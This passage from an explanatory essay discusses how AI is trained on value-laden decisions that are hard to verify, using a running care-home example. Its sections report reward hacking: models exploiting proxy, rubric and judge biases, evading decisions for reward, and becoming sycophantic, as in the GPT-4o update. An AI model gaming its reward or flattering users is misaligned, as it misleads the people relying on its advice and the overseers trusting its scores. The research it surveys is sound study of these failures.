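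The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score fitted the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from the starting model's. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The curve peaks where its slope, a − b − b log d, is zero, so the best distance and the gain there are

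d* = e^(a/b − 1) and R(d*) = b · d*

If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at a distance of about 4.5, with a gain of about 1.8. The gain falls back to zero at a distance of about 12.2, and on this curve any further training leaves the model worse than when it started. The distance at which the gain reaches zero is always e, or about 2.7, times the distance at the peak. The formula breaks down very close to the starting point, where it gives an infinite slope.

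Quality rises at first because the model's early answers vary a lot and the proxy usually scores the good ones higher. Training makes those answers more common. Once most answers are decent, differences in their scores depend more and more on the proxy's mistakes.

As with a noisy verifier, simple random mistakes should slow progress but not reverse it. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. On average, the share of any gain in proxy score that is real is then

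Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy's score is real. Gao and colleagues point out that the observed fall must therefore have another cause, such as a different kind of noise. Systematic error is a likely cause. Training moves the model towards answers unlike any in the comparison data, and the proxy scores some of these far too high. For example, among ordinary replies to the daughter, the more sympathetic ones may well be better. But a model rewarded for sympathy for long enough could end up giving her three paragraphs of sympathy and no advice.

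An imperfect proxy doesn't always produce this curve. For example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every score is harmless because it still ranks all the answers correctly (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). However, training a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods.

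A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not improve the trade-off in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where it worked like stopping early. Larger reward models and more comparisons did help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much a given amount of preference data can achieve. In their theory, the gain in true quality cannot exceed

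σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given request. The developer should therefore let K grow only about as fast as log(pM). Because of the logarithm, extra data helps very little. To double the limit, a developer with a thousand relevant comparisons would need roughly a trillion. Results from experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely fitted the predicted shape.

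This limit assumes that the developer chooses which answers to compare without knowing how good they are. Collecting new comparisons as the model changes can slow over-optimisation, but the gains shrink with each round, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). The survey adds that a reward model that reasons better is not necessarily harder to exploit. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that accuracy on tests is necessary but not sufficient for a reward model to train a model well.

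The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues both use a larger model's score as "true quality". They can show how training departs from that score, but not whether the score is a good standard.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user seems to believe, even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how a small bias in the reward can become a large one in the model. In the ideal case, training with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

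Suppose the daughter writes that her father is safe on his own, which is false, and the starting model agrees with her 30 per cent of the time. If agreeing answers score 1 point higher than the others and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e², or about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement to 76 per cent. If the starting model had never agreed with her, the odds would have stayed at zero.

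The extra point can come from the raters. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites evidence that raters prefer sycophantic answers to correct ones at significant rates, and argues that no amount of preference data can remove the problem. That may be true of data alone, but developers can also change the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty for agreement that stops sycophancy from rising during training and otherwise changes the result as little as possible.

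They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. That is possible for a claim about the father's safety. But if the daughter writes that a good daughter would keep him at home, facts alone won't show whether agreeing with her is flattery or good advice.

In one public example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and the new version became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

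The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an explanation quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that the company's usual evaluations and small user tests showed no problems. Some experts had been uneasy about the model's style, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because its results were good.

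OpenAI also admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*. Thumbs-up ratings are likely to be least reliable for such advice, because people give them long before they know how the advice turned out.

### Checklists and principles

A rubric replaces a rater's overall impression with a checklist. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a strong model write 7 to 20 criteria for each request, and another model judged the answers against them. In one version, the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

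r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

A rubric for the care question might rate asking what the father wants as essential, comparing costs and suggesting a professional assessment as important, and mentioning a trial stay as optional. The pitfall might be promising that a home will stop his decline. A reply that does everything right except ask what he wants would score 2.6 out of 3.6, or 0.72.

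The version that worked best gave the judge the whole rubric and had it give a single score. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, a small model trained this way with model-written rubrics scored 35.9 per cent, compared with 23.9 per cent when the judge had no rubric. Training with physicians' rubrics gave a similar result, 34.8 per cent. The model-written rubrics were worse when the model writing them had no reference answer, and the score fell to 32.0 per cent.

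The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers both in training and in the main HealthBench tests, which may have inflated the gains. But training with rubrics also beat training on marks given without a rubric on GPQA-Diamond, a science exam with fixed answers, so the improvement probably did not come entirely from fitting answers to the judge's preferences. Rubrics can be useful in checkable subjects too. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is right.

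In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the familiar pattern again with longer training. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and had a stronger judge grade it on a separate test. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. When Yang and colleagues randomly left out about half of the criteria at each step, so that the same shortcut would not always work, the score still fell 16.4 points. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins.

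Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to see which ones a model would exploit. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without the planted bias raised its score to 47.4, but training with a judge that gave a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Models found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. In two of the eight set-ups, they never exploited the planted bias.

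Better judges solve only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria that a judge newly marked as met during training on medical questions. With a weak judge, a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected 39 per cent of these judgements early in training and 65 per cent later. With a strong judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

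But even with the strong judge, the rubrics were a misleading measure of quality. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

A likely reason for the decline is that about 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something and less than 9 per cent rewarded avoiding something, although Mahmoud and colleagues have not shown that this was the cause. It is fairly easy to list what advice about care homes should mention, but much harder to list every way it could mislead an exhausted daughter.

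A model can also earn rewards by avoiding a decision. In a small study of legal reasoning, *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on surface signs of expertise. It used more citations and jargon but stopped committing to an answer, which the reward didn't penalize. The daughter could similarly get a reply that mentions everything without making a recommendation. That might be honest uncertainty, but a checklist of topics wouldn't distinguish it from evasion.

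Written principles are more general than rubrics. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a principle to choose the better of two answers, and its choices help train the reward model. Developers need far fewer human ratings, and anyone can read the principles. But principles often conflict in hard cases. Respect for the father's independence favours leaving him at home, while concern for his safety favours the move. If the principles don't rank the two, the judge model's training determines which counts for more. Gunjal and colleagues also found that using one generic list of criteria for every request worked worse than using specific rubrics, because the list missed what mattered in each case.

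### Borrowed answer keys

Developers can also compare a model's answer with an existing good answer. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model picks out keywords from a reference answer. A program then checks how many of them appear in the new answer in the same order, and other short programs check features of style such as length. On five tests of open-ended requests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8 when trained with this method, compared with 37.3 when trained with a reward model.

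If the reference reply covers safety, wishes, cost and a trial stay in that order, a reply that covers the same points but puts the father's wishes before safety scores 0.75 for content, because only three of the four keywords are in order. A reply that advises against a trial stay still gets credit for using the phrase. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers in this study, so the standard was another model's idea of a good reply.

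Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned about 20,000 preference records into multiple-choice questions. The model reads a request and two replies, and earns a reward for picking the reply the record marks as better. Their larger model averaged 3.29 points more across seven tests with this method than with RLHF. Training on these questions alone made its replies too short, so they mixed in a little training with a reward model.

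The grading program makes almost no mistakes because it only compares two letters, but that doesn't make the answer key right. If raters preferred the reply that told the daughter to stop feeling guilty and book a place, the model earns a reward for agreeing with them, whether or not they were right.

### Forecasts and debates

Forecasts can be checked against what happens. The care question contains several, such as whether the father will have a serious fall within a year if he stays at home. A developer can train a model on past cases with a squared-error score, which rewards honest estimates and gives no credit for flattery. The AI system that won a Metaculus cup shows that AI forecasts can become very good, although the win alone doesn't show how much training on resolved questions contributed.

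Suppose the model predicts a 30 per cent risk of a serious fall at home and a 10 per cent risk in care. These forecasts would help the daughter a lot. But the people in the records who moved probably differed from those who stayed, so the comparison is less reliable than either forecast alone. Somebody must also choose what to forecast, and records are more likely to include falls than loneliness. Even with two perfect forecasts, she would have to decide whether lowering the risk by 20 percentage points justifies taking her father out of a house he loves.

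In debate, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and the one that convinces a judge earns the reward. The hope is that the judge will recognise a flaw she could not have found alone once the other model points it out. If one model claims that the local care home has specialist dementia nurses, the other can produce an inspection report that contradicts it. The judge can then apply her existing standard to questions she could not have checked herself.

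Models may learn to win with arguments that are persuasive but bad. AI systems are already more persuasive than champion debaters, so judges could be easy to mislead. An equally persuasive opponent may offset this, but only if the truth is easier to defend than to attack.

Debate helps less when the disagreement is about values. It can still correct factual mistakes and expose inconsistencies, and a judge may change her mind when she hears a consideration she had overlooked. But two judges who accept the same facts can choose different winners if one cares more about safety and the other about independence. Training then teaches the models to appeal to the values of whichever judge the developer chose.

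This problem mostly disappears if the models argue to inform the daughter and she makes up her own mind. Her father could still object that the decision is his.

### Cheaper checks and substituted standards

Some parts of a score check a standard that people already share. For example, everyone agrees that advice about care homes should get the fees right, so a judge model that catches wrong figures saves an expert's time. Developers can measure the judge's mistakes by comparing its grades with experts' grades on enough new cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that matched people's labels 80 per cent of the time on the small set used to tune it, but only 51.9 per cent on the full set.

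Other parts substitute one group's standard for a contested one. Suppose a rubric gives 1.0 for asking what the father wants and 0.7 for comparing costs. A reply that only asks what he wants beats one that only compares costs, and swapping the weights reverses the order. A judge could apply either rubric perfectly, so a more accurate judge would not show which weights are right. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model labelled each criterion as essential, important or optional, and Gunjal and colleagues chose the weight for each label. Setting weights this way may do little harm for a chemistry question, but it would settle in advance much of what the daughter is asking.

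One way to tell whether a disagreement is about values or facts is to ask whether well-informed people would still disagree after correcting every factual mistake. If they would, a single score favours one side, and a popular chatbot spreads that choice widely. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that no single default could reflect every preference of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

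In the summer of 2025, OpenAI was rumoured to have a "universal verifier" that would make reinforcement learning work in every field. The Decoder reported in 2026 that nothing concrete had shipped. The rubric formula is already universal in a limited sense. It can score an algebra answer, because an answer key is a rubric with one criterion, and it can score advice about a care home, but somebody has to supply the criteria and their weights. Even a verifier that could check any stated standard perfectly could not grade an answer to the daughter's question until someone had decided how much her father's independence should count.

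## What makes a decision value-laden

Suppose the daughter and one of her brothers accept the same forecasts of their father's risk of a serious fall at home and in care. They also agree about the fees, how much he would miss his house and how tired she is. She still thinks he should move, and her brother thinks he should stay. The decision is value-laden because they disagree about how much safety matters compared with living where he wants to live.

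The test of whether people who agreed on every fact would still disagree about what to do can mislead. They may disagree only because one of them has made an arithmetic mistake or stands to inherit the house. They may also agree only because they share a value. Hardly anyone would let a water company save money by leaving lead in the supply, but this depends on caring more about children's health than about the savings. It therefore also helps to ask whether somebody could disagree without getting any fact wrong. In the case of lead, such people are so rare that a developer can treat the shared value as a fixed standard, but there is no such standard for the care home.

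### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume noted that writers on morality would describe how things are and then, without explanation, start to claim how things ought to be. Facts alone don't logically imply what anyone ought to do. The father has twice left the gas on and will probably do it again, but it doesn't follow that he ought to move. That conclusion needs another premise that already contains an "ought", such as that his family ought to prevent a fire even if he loses his home.

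In 1964, John Searle offered a well-known counterexample to Hume's claim that facts alone cannot imply an "ought". Searle argued that if Jones sincerely promises to pay Smith five dollars, he has placed himself under an obligation, so he ought to pay. Hume's defenders reply that this works only with the unstated premise that people ought to keep their promises. Even if they are right, the example shows how easily an ordinary description can hide a value. A developer who has a judge model check whether a reply is "safe" or "helpful" hides a value in the same way.

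Moral realists can accept Hume's point about logic and still deny that morality is a matter of opinion. They think some moral claims, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, are true whatever anyone believes. No instrument detects wrongness, but some realists compare morality to mathematics, since no instrument detects that there are infinitely many primes either. Others think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, perhaps about well-being. They think we have to discover this identity, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O, because we could not work it out by logic alone.

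If moral realists are right, "every fact" in the test has to mean every non-moral fact, because people who also agreed on the moral facts would have nothing left to disagree about. An AI system could then be better than people at ethics in much the same sense as it can be better at algebra. But even then, we would have no verifier for moral claims. A program can check mathematicians' work because they agree closely enough on axioms and rules of proof, but moral philosophers agree on nothing comparable. People who reject realism can still say that some moral judgements are worse than others, for instance because they are ignorant or inconsistent, but they also have no verifier for judgements without such faults.

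### A drug that is probably safe

Values also enter decisions that look purely technical. Suppose a regulator is considering a drug that has probability p of being safe. It brings a benefit B if it is safe and does harm H if it isn't, and rejecting it changes nothing. Approval is better on average when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

p > H / (B + H)

Everyone accepts that p is 0.9, and two regulators agree about the result of every trial. One thinks the harm would be four times as bad as the benefit would be good, so her threshold is 4/5, or 0.80, and she approves the drug. The other thinks the harm would be nineteen times as bad, so his threshold is 19/20, or 0.95, and he rejects it.

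Better prediction makes p more accurate but doesn't determine H/B. It may still resolve the regulators' disagreement. If an AI system found a pattern in the trial data that raised p to 0.97, both regulators would approve the drug, and if it lowered p to 0.75, both would reject it. If p moved only to 0.92, they would still disagree.

This simple version of the decision fails the test, because two regulators who knew for certain whether the drug was safe would agree. They disagree about how to act before all the facts are in, but regulators nearly always have to act before then. Many real drugs also help some patients and harm others. If nobody can tell in advance which patients a drug will help, regulators could know exactly what share it helps and still disagree. A system that could identify the patients at risk would help a great deal, since the regulators could then approve the drug for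 everyone else.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

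A natural objection is that scientists can report the probability and let someone else decide. An AI company might say that its model does the same. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has already accepted the hypothesis that the evidence is that strong. That doesn't seem to follow, because a scientist can offer 0.9 as a rough estimate without treating it as settled.

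Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, points out that by the time a probability reaches the regulator, researchers have already made choices that risk error, and the regulator never hears about them. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Researchers must choose how large a difference between dosed and undosed rats counts as a real effect. A stricter standard produces fewer false alarms, which lead to needless costs for industry, but it misses more real harms, which leads to rules that don't protect the public. Using more rats would reduce both errors, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

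Pathologists also had to use judgement when they examined the slides. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential study in 1978. Other experts re-examined the same slides of rat livers in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the request of the paper industry, and each group counted a different number of tumours. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed, so they voted on the slides, and the state of Maine relaxed its regulation after their reading. Hiding which rats had received dioxin normally guards against bias, but the pathologists could recognise the rats given higher doses by their visibly damaged livers, and most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

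A developer who wanted to train a model on these slides would have to use one of the three readings as the answer key, and choosing the key would also mean choosing how cautious to be about borderline tumours. The model might then match the key almost perfectly, and its low error rate would look like a purely technical achievement even though it depended on that choice.

Douglas does not think that values count as evidence. A pathologist's hope that dioxins are harmless gives her no more reason to think that a growth is benign. Her values bear only on how much evidence to require, given the consequences of being wrong. Better methods can reduce the number of borderline cases, but *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) argues that no formal method can resolve all of these trade-offs.

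### Why a verifier may be missing

A value-laden decision can lack a verifier for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

The most familiar feature of value-laden decisions is that people disagree about them. A program can easily check whether a decision follows a threshold of 0.80 or 0.95, but somebody has to choose between the two. Regulators need an acceptable way to make that choice.

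Sometimes the standard for a decision is the affected person's own choice. Suppose a man wants to propose to his girlfriend, and a model that has read all her messages predicts with 99 per cent confidence that she will say yes. He still has to ask her, because even if the prediction is right, they are not engaged until she agrees. Similarly, a patient has to consent to an operation herself, however well a model can predict her decision. Her doctor can easily ask what she wants, but until she decides, there is no correct answer to check the prediction against.

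A moral question may also have a true answer that nobody knows. How much the suffering of a fish matters may be one such question. Agreement would not be a reliable check on the answer, because whole societies have agreed on moral views that were badly wrong, as many did about slavery. A vote would only record what people think now. Further argument might help, and so might research on what fish can feel.

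All three reasons apply to the care home case. The children disagree, the father has his own wishes, and there may be a true answer to how much of her life a daughter owes a parent, but nobody in the family knows it.

### Combining people's rankings

One obvious way to settle a disagreement is to combine people's views. Suppose the three children are choosing between a care home, a live-in carer and leaving things as they are.

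- The daughter prefers the care home, then the carer, then no change.
- Her older brother prefers the carer, then no change, then the care home.
- Her younger brother prefers no change, then the care home, then the carer.

Two of the three children prefer the care home to the carer, two prefer the carer to no change, and two prefer no change to the care home. Whatever the family chooses, a majority would prefer another option, even though each child's ranking is consistent.

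The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty isn't limited to majority voting. Suppose at least two people each rank at least three options, and we want a rule for combining their rankings into a group ranking. Four requirements for the rule seem reasonable.

1. It produces a complete and consistent group ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
2. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
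3. The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails the first, as the family found. A developer can choose which condition to give up, but that choice will favour some people over others in some cases, so it is partly a value judgement.

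Developers already make such a choice, perhaps without realising it, when they train a reward model on people's preferences. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), in an idealised setting the reward model ranks answers by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, and it breaks Arrow's third condition.

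For example, suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a reply that recommends the care home, and 40 prefer one that recommends staying. The care-home reply ranks first. The developer then adds a clumsier version of the reply that recommends staying, and every rater places it just below the original. The care-home reply beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its score averages 60. The original staying reply beats the care-home reply 40 per cent of the time and the clumsier version every time, so its score averages 70 and it moves into first place, even though no rater has changed their mind about the father.

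This matters in practice because language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, but the developer still has to specify which answers count as similar. They also show that a reward model that has to score every answer with one limited formula can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on which is better.

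Another way to avoid Arrow's theorem is to measure how strongly people feel, since the theorem concerns rules that use only rankings. A single comparison from each rater can't show this, because a population that doesn't care either way gives the same totals as one evenly split between passionate opponents. Two comparisons per rater can be enough under certain assumptions, but somebody still has to decide how to combine the feelings. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to every rater, while another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but if the developer instead multiplies the values for one rater from each half, the first reply wins by 4 to 3. Choosing between the average and the product means deciding how much to care about people who do badly.

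*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should make these choices openly. It proposes using social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. In a later proposal, included in Halpern and colleagues' survey, the model picks its answer at random, with probabilities set so that no other mixture of answers would be preferred on average. For the three children, each option would get a probability of one third. This represents the disagreement fairly but doesn't help the family much, and a chatbot that used it could give three daughters in the same position three different recommendations.

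Despite Arrow's theorem, majority voting works well if everyone judges the options along one scale, such as from least care to most, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The younger brother broke this pattern by ranking the middle option last. Even a vote with a clear winner may settle what the family does, but it gives the people who lost no new reason to think they were mistaken about what the family should do.

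A vote can be evidence of the truth under some conditions. If 101 raters each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) discusses this result, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, as a reason to train models on the moral judgements of large crowds. But if each rater has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time. Doctors who disagree about a mole can have it biopsied, as Schuster and Kilov point out, but no similar procedure settles a moral dispute. So on controversial moral questions, nobody can show that the raters are right more than half the time.

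### Ratings of AI moral advice

It still makes sense to ask how competent a moral adviser is when people disagree about values. Some moral advice is plainly bad, and an adviser can be better or worse at noticing what matters in a case. Many of the studies simply ask people what they think of the advice.

In the best-known study, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times column The Ethicist. Nine hundred Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain some of the difference.

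Writing style could seriously distort the results of such studies. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 Americans rated moral judgements by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to GPT-4's writing style.

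Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) dealt with some of these problems in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write more like him, and they used 20 dilemmas the newspaper published after the model's release, so it could not have been trained on his answers. Their raters included clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. People who rated one piece of advice at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally useful. Those who saw both chose GPT-4's 57 per cent of the time. Most of this preference came from online participants, who chose GPT-4's advice 59.6 per cent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 of them made these choices, so chance could easily explain their result.

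These models are old, although Meincke and colleagues published in March 2026. Studies of newer models mostly don't use ratings of advice. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, took dilemmas for which human experts had written checklists of what a good analysis should consider, and asked models to write their own. Claude Opus 4.6's checklists covered 89 per cent of what the experts had listed, and GPT-5.4's covered 88 per cent. Models also raised many considerations that the experts had left out.

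But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters covered 81 per cent, which suggests that listing the considerations is the easy part. An answer that just lists the father's safety and his independence can get full marks without showing which should matter more. Zhu and Lazar think models can weigh considerations too, and point out that the models' full answers scored 18 points higher on average after GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the models being scored, had rewritten the human criteria that were too specific. This is weaker evidence, because more general criteria are easier to meet. They accept that their method can't test whether a recommendation follows from the analysis behind it.

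*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gives GPT-5 an average score of 89 out of 100 and people 74. The scores combine 14 criteria: five from theories of duty, five from theories of virtue and four from utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on overall welfare. Someone who thinks only welfare matters would have no reason to accept the combined score as a measure of moral quality.

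Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Scientific American that the moral reasoning of language models is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human". The studies make it hard to argue that models give obviously poor moral advice. But a high rating shows that raters liked the advice, and they could all be making the same mistake. No one in these studies followed the advice and reported what happened. The raters may be good judges of whether a reply is thoughtful and takes everyone into account, but a dilemma is hard because people can't reliably recognise the right answer.

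A model can be consistent without having good moral judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for the quality of its moral arguments. The model became more willing to reach a verdict and changed its mind less often when the material was reordered. But it also accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables. The daughter might find such a model very reassuring, but it would be most likely to mislead her when she had described the situation unfairly.

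A model's moral advice can also change without anyone being able to say whether it has improved. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. Many people would disagree with a utilitarian who called this progress.

High ratings have even less to do with authority. Readers write to Appiah because they value his opinion, but he has no power to make them follow it. If a model gives better advice than he does, readers have a reason to consult it as well, or instead. It would be odd to conclude that the model may force its advice on readers when he may not.

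### Deferring to an oracle

Imagine an oracle whose competence is supported by much better evidence than ratings. It has answered thousands of moral questions, and whenever people have later reached a settled view, often after decades of argument, that view has matched its original answer. The daughter asks it about the care home, and it replies, without giving reasons, that her father should move. Should she believe it?

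There is a good case that she should. She trusts her father's doctor about his medicines without understanding the chemistry. She knows that her exhaustion might be distorting her judgement in one direction, or her guilt in the other. Most of us would think it sensible for her to give a wise friend's opinion a lot of weight. It would be rather self-indulgent to ignore a better adviser, at some risk to her father, because she wanted to work out the answer herself.

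Philosophers who distrust moral deference usually reply that she would lack understanding. She couldn't explain to her father why he should go, and she wouldn't know whether the advice still held if his memory improved a little. This is a real loss, especially since he deserves an explanation. It gives her reason to ask the oracle to explain its answer, or to keep thinking after hearing it, but little reason to believe the answer is wrong.

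The harder problem is knowing whether the oracle was reliable. Its record consists of agreement with views that people settled on later, but those views may be wrong, and people may even have settled on them because the oracle was persuasive. Real systems don't have even this record. *Limitations of Computational Morality* notes that claims about artificial moral experts also depend on the existence of moral expertise, which some philosophers doubt.

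Now suppose the oracle is certainly reliable and explains itself well. The father understands its reasons and still wants to stay. He is probably making a mistake. The daughter could then ask the oracle whether she may move him against his will. It might answer that she may not, because it is his life and he is still able to decide. That answer is consistent with the first, and if she trusted the oracle about where he should live, she would have just as much reason to trust it about this.

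## Whether the gap is fundamental

No such oracle exists, and people disagree about whether anyone could build one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he is 90 per cent sure that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses" within ten years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty", quoted in Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, by contrast, thinks more of the same training will never get AI systems there.

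To call the gap fundamental is to make at least one of four claims.

1. No possible machine could judge well.
2. Outcome-based training cannot produce good judgement.
3. Present methods can produce good judgement, but later and at greater cost than skill at checkable tasks.
4. Some decisions have no answer that any amount of competence could find.

Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. For example, if models improve slowly and expensively at judgement, that supports claim 3 and counts against claim 2.

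### The case for a limit

In *Infinite midwit*, a 2026 essay in Experimental History, Mastroianni divides intelligence into two kinds. Objective intelligence solves problems with clear boundaries and checkable answers, such as finding the cube root of 38,126. Subjective intelligence deals with vague problems, such as how to live a good life, where it may be unclear whether anyone has succeeded. He thinks that developers can train objective intelligence because they can measure it, but that they cannot train subjective intelligence at all.

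Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who score well on one intelligence test tend to score well on others, which suggests a single general ability. Mastroianni replies that every test needs questions with agreed answers, so these tests can only measure objective intelligence. Most AI benchmarks would have the same limitation.

His main evidence is writing. Models rarely make grammatical mistakes, but he finds their prose lifeless, and he cites three other writers who recently reached the same conclusion. He occasionally checks whether the leading models can write his essays better than he can, and so far they can't. He finds it hard to describe what is missing, and he thinks this is the problem, because "you can't minimize what you can't measure".

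A related argument concerns research taste. It may take ten years to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing. Peer reviewers can give an opinion much sooner, but they often fail to see which work will matter, and a reward model trained on their opinions would learn the same mistakes. If developers can grade these choices only by their long-term results, they would wait decades for enough grades to train on.

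Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends the argument to most of the economy. He thinks nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. Programmers have left an enormous record of their work on GitHub, but there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of investment in a young company). Learning more from each example won't help if there are no examples. Reed doubts that simulation would help either, because nobody knows what customers will buy until they have the chance to buy it.

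These arguments support different claims. When Mastroianni writes that a computer "can't know any of this", he suggests that no machine could do it, but his point about measurement applies only to training. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but expects it to require a long and expensive period in which AI systems practise in the real economy, which is a version of claim 3.

### Whether any machine could judge well

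An argument that no machine could ever judge well has to cover machines very unlike today's. Mastroianni's argument is about experience. He thinks a reader whose partner has stopped loving her can recognise a good description of what that is like, while a computer "can only read the cookbook; it can't taste the meal".

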